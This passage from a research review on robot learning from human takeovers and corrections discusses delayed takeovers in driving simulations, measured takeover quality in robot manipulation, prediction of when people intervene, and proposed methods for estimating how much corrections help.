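In one test, a simulated humanoid learned separately from three equal-sized sets of takeovers, copying them with Kelly and colleagues' method. Its reward was 4,165 when the takeovers came promptly, 3,714 with an average delay and 3,343 with a long one. Its runs ended early about three times as often with the long delay as with prompt takeovers. A program supplied the takeovers because the humanoid is too difficult for people to control, so the experiment measures the effect of delay but not how long people wait.

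In three simulated driving tasks, people took over from the car and were often late unintentionally. Some failed to react in time, while others saw a mistake develop slowly and waited to see whether the car would recover. After each takeover, the person graded the delay from 1, for a minor mistake, to 4, for a crash that had already happened or that they could no longer prevent.

Zhu and colleagues use these grades to compare stretches of driving. Suppose a person who tolerates 3 units of error takes over during one stretch, and a person who tolerates only 2 lets another stretch pass without taking over. The first stretch must contain more than 3 units of error and the second less than 2, so the first is worse. If the tolerances were swapped, the car could not rank the two stretches. The car learns a cost for each action from many such comparisons, then learns to avoid high-cost actions as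 well as to copy the takeovers.

| Driving task | Runs ending in a crash or similar failure, copying only | With delay taken into account |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 85% | 34% |
| Roundabout | 36% | 24% |
| Intersection | 45% | 40% |

Part of the gain on the highway came from extra driving that nobody supervised. Without it, the failure rate was 50 per cent. The rate was 58 per cent when the researchers replaced people's own grades with rough targets set beforehand. It rose to 99 per cent when the car learned from comparisons alone, without a second training term that assigned a known penalty to distorted versions of the expert's actions. Comparisons alone had also failed to train flexible policies in the experiments by Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues.

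A competing method treated driving as good if it didn't lead to a takeover, and it failed in every highway run. When people react late, they have already allowed the driving that caused the emergency.

### Takeovers that lose ground

Teegavarapu and colleagues examined the quality of takeovers most closely, using recordings they made of people supervising a simulated robot. They trained a reference policy for each of the three tasks and used it to estimate how many steps a good controller would need to finish from any position. They could then score a takeover by how much closer it brought the robot to success.

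Suppose the robot is 40 steps from finishing when the person takes over. If it is 30 steps away after 20 steps of human control, the score is 10/20, or 0.5. If it is 45 steps away, the score is −0.25. A good controller would score 1. In the study, 83 per cent of takeovers scored below 1 and 30.1 per cent scored below zero.

People also did worse during takeovers than when they demonstrated the task from the start. After a person's action in a takeover, the robot was on average 3.16 times as many steps from the goal as it would have been after the best action, compared with 1.91 times in full demonstrations. Difficult starting positions may explain some of this, since people take over when something has already gone wrong. The controls were also awkward, with two camera views and a hand-held device that moved the gripper. *ROVE* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots, also treats takeovers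 as mixed in quality.

These figures are strong evidence against treating every takeover as optimal, but weaker evidence against treating every takeover as an improvement, because an improvement only has to be better than what the robot would have done instead. A takeover that loses five steps is still an improvement if the robot was about to knock the object off the table.

A second measure does compare the person's action with the robot's. The person's was better in 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections, depending on the participant. The lowest figure is barely above chance. But the measure scores each action as if a good controller took over immediately afterwards. If a robot is stuck pressing against the edge of a bowl, one more press counts as a loss of only a step or so, even though the robot would have gone on pressing. The comparison therefore undervalues corrections that free a stuck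 robot.

The reference policy can also mark a sensible action as poor. Teegavarapu and colleagues note that a person may grasp an object from the left when the trained policy would grasp it from the right. Both can work, but switching between them takes extra time.

The researchers tested how much stalled progress matters compared with the current error by trying to predict takeovers on data they had set aside. Precision is the share of predicted takeovers that happened, and recall is the share of actual takeovers that the model predicted.

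| Basis for the prediction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, at people's average rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| How bad the robot's current action is | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Progress over the last nine steps | 17.5% | 60.6% |

Progress was the better predictor, but more than four-fifths of its predictions were still wrong. According to the paper, participants intervened when the robot seemed to be failing or making too little progress, so the instructions may have encouraged this pattern. In *When, Where, and What to Correct*, a classifier that used the robot's preceding states found the start of 17 of 36 new corrections in the marker task, which also suggests that the timing of corrections is only partly predictable.

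When simulated supervisors step in can affect which learning methods appear to work best. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six methods by their success with four real supervisors, then repeated the ranking with simulated ones. The simulated supervisor that reacted to stalled progress produced the same ranking as the real supervisors. The one that reacted to bad actions produced a different ranking, which favoured copying. Some of copying's apparent success in simulation may therefore come from simulated supervisors stepping in at unusually convenient moments.

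### Which assumptions hold up

The assumption with the least support is that people approve of whatever they don't correct. They miss failures, wait to see whether the robot will recover, and often step in near the end. A robot can still learn something from uncorrected behaviour, but it should give it much less weight than a correction.

It is reasonable to assume that the end point of a correction is optimal when the target is a visible hole, but this is a poor assumption for the movements people make during a takeover. There is only weak evidence for the effort trade-off, and the study that tested it made pushing easy.

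The central claim, that a correction is usually better than what the robot would have done, is plausible but largely unmeasured. Some corrections will inevitably make things worse. Coactive learning can tolerate these if corrections are good enough on average, but nobody has estimated how good physical corrections are on average.

Researchers could measure how much a correction helps in a simulator by saving the robot's state and policy when a person steps in, then letting the same policy continue alone from that state, perhaps 20 times to allow for chance. The improvement is the difference between the outcome with the correction and the outcome without it. Dividing this difference by the gap between the robot's outcome alone and the best possible outcome gives α for that correction. Adding up the negative differences gives the total harm done by bad corrections.

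Researchers could make a rougher estimate without new participants, because the recordings behind the two later timing papers include where the robot planned to go, where the person let go and which hole was correct. They could calculate how much closer each correction brought the shape to the correct hole, separately for the competent and incompetent robots. Checking the group labels would also settle which robot's failures people missed more often.

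Preferences need a different test, because there is no single correct height for a mug. Participants could correct a robot arm, then watch its original plan and the corrected path without being told which is which, and choose the one they prefer. An accidental tilt would then count against the correction only if it bothered them. Half the participants should teach a robot that learns from their corrections, since people may correct differently once they can see that it helps.
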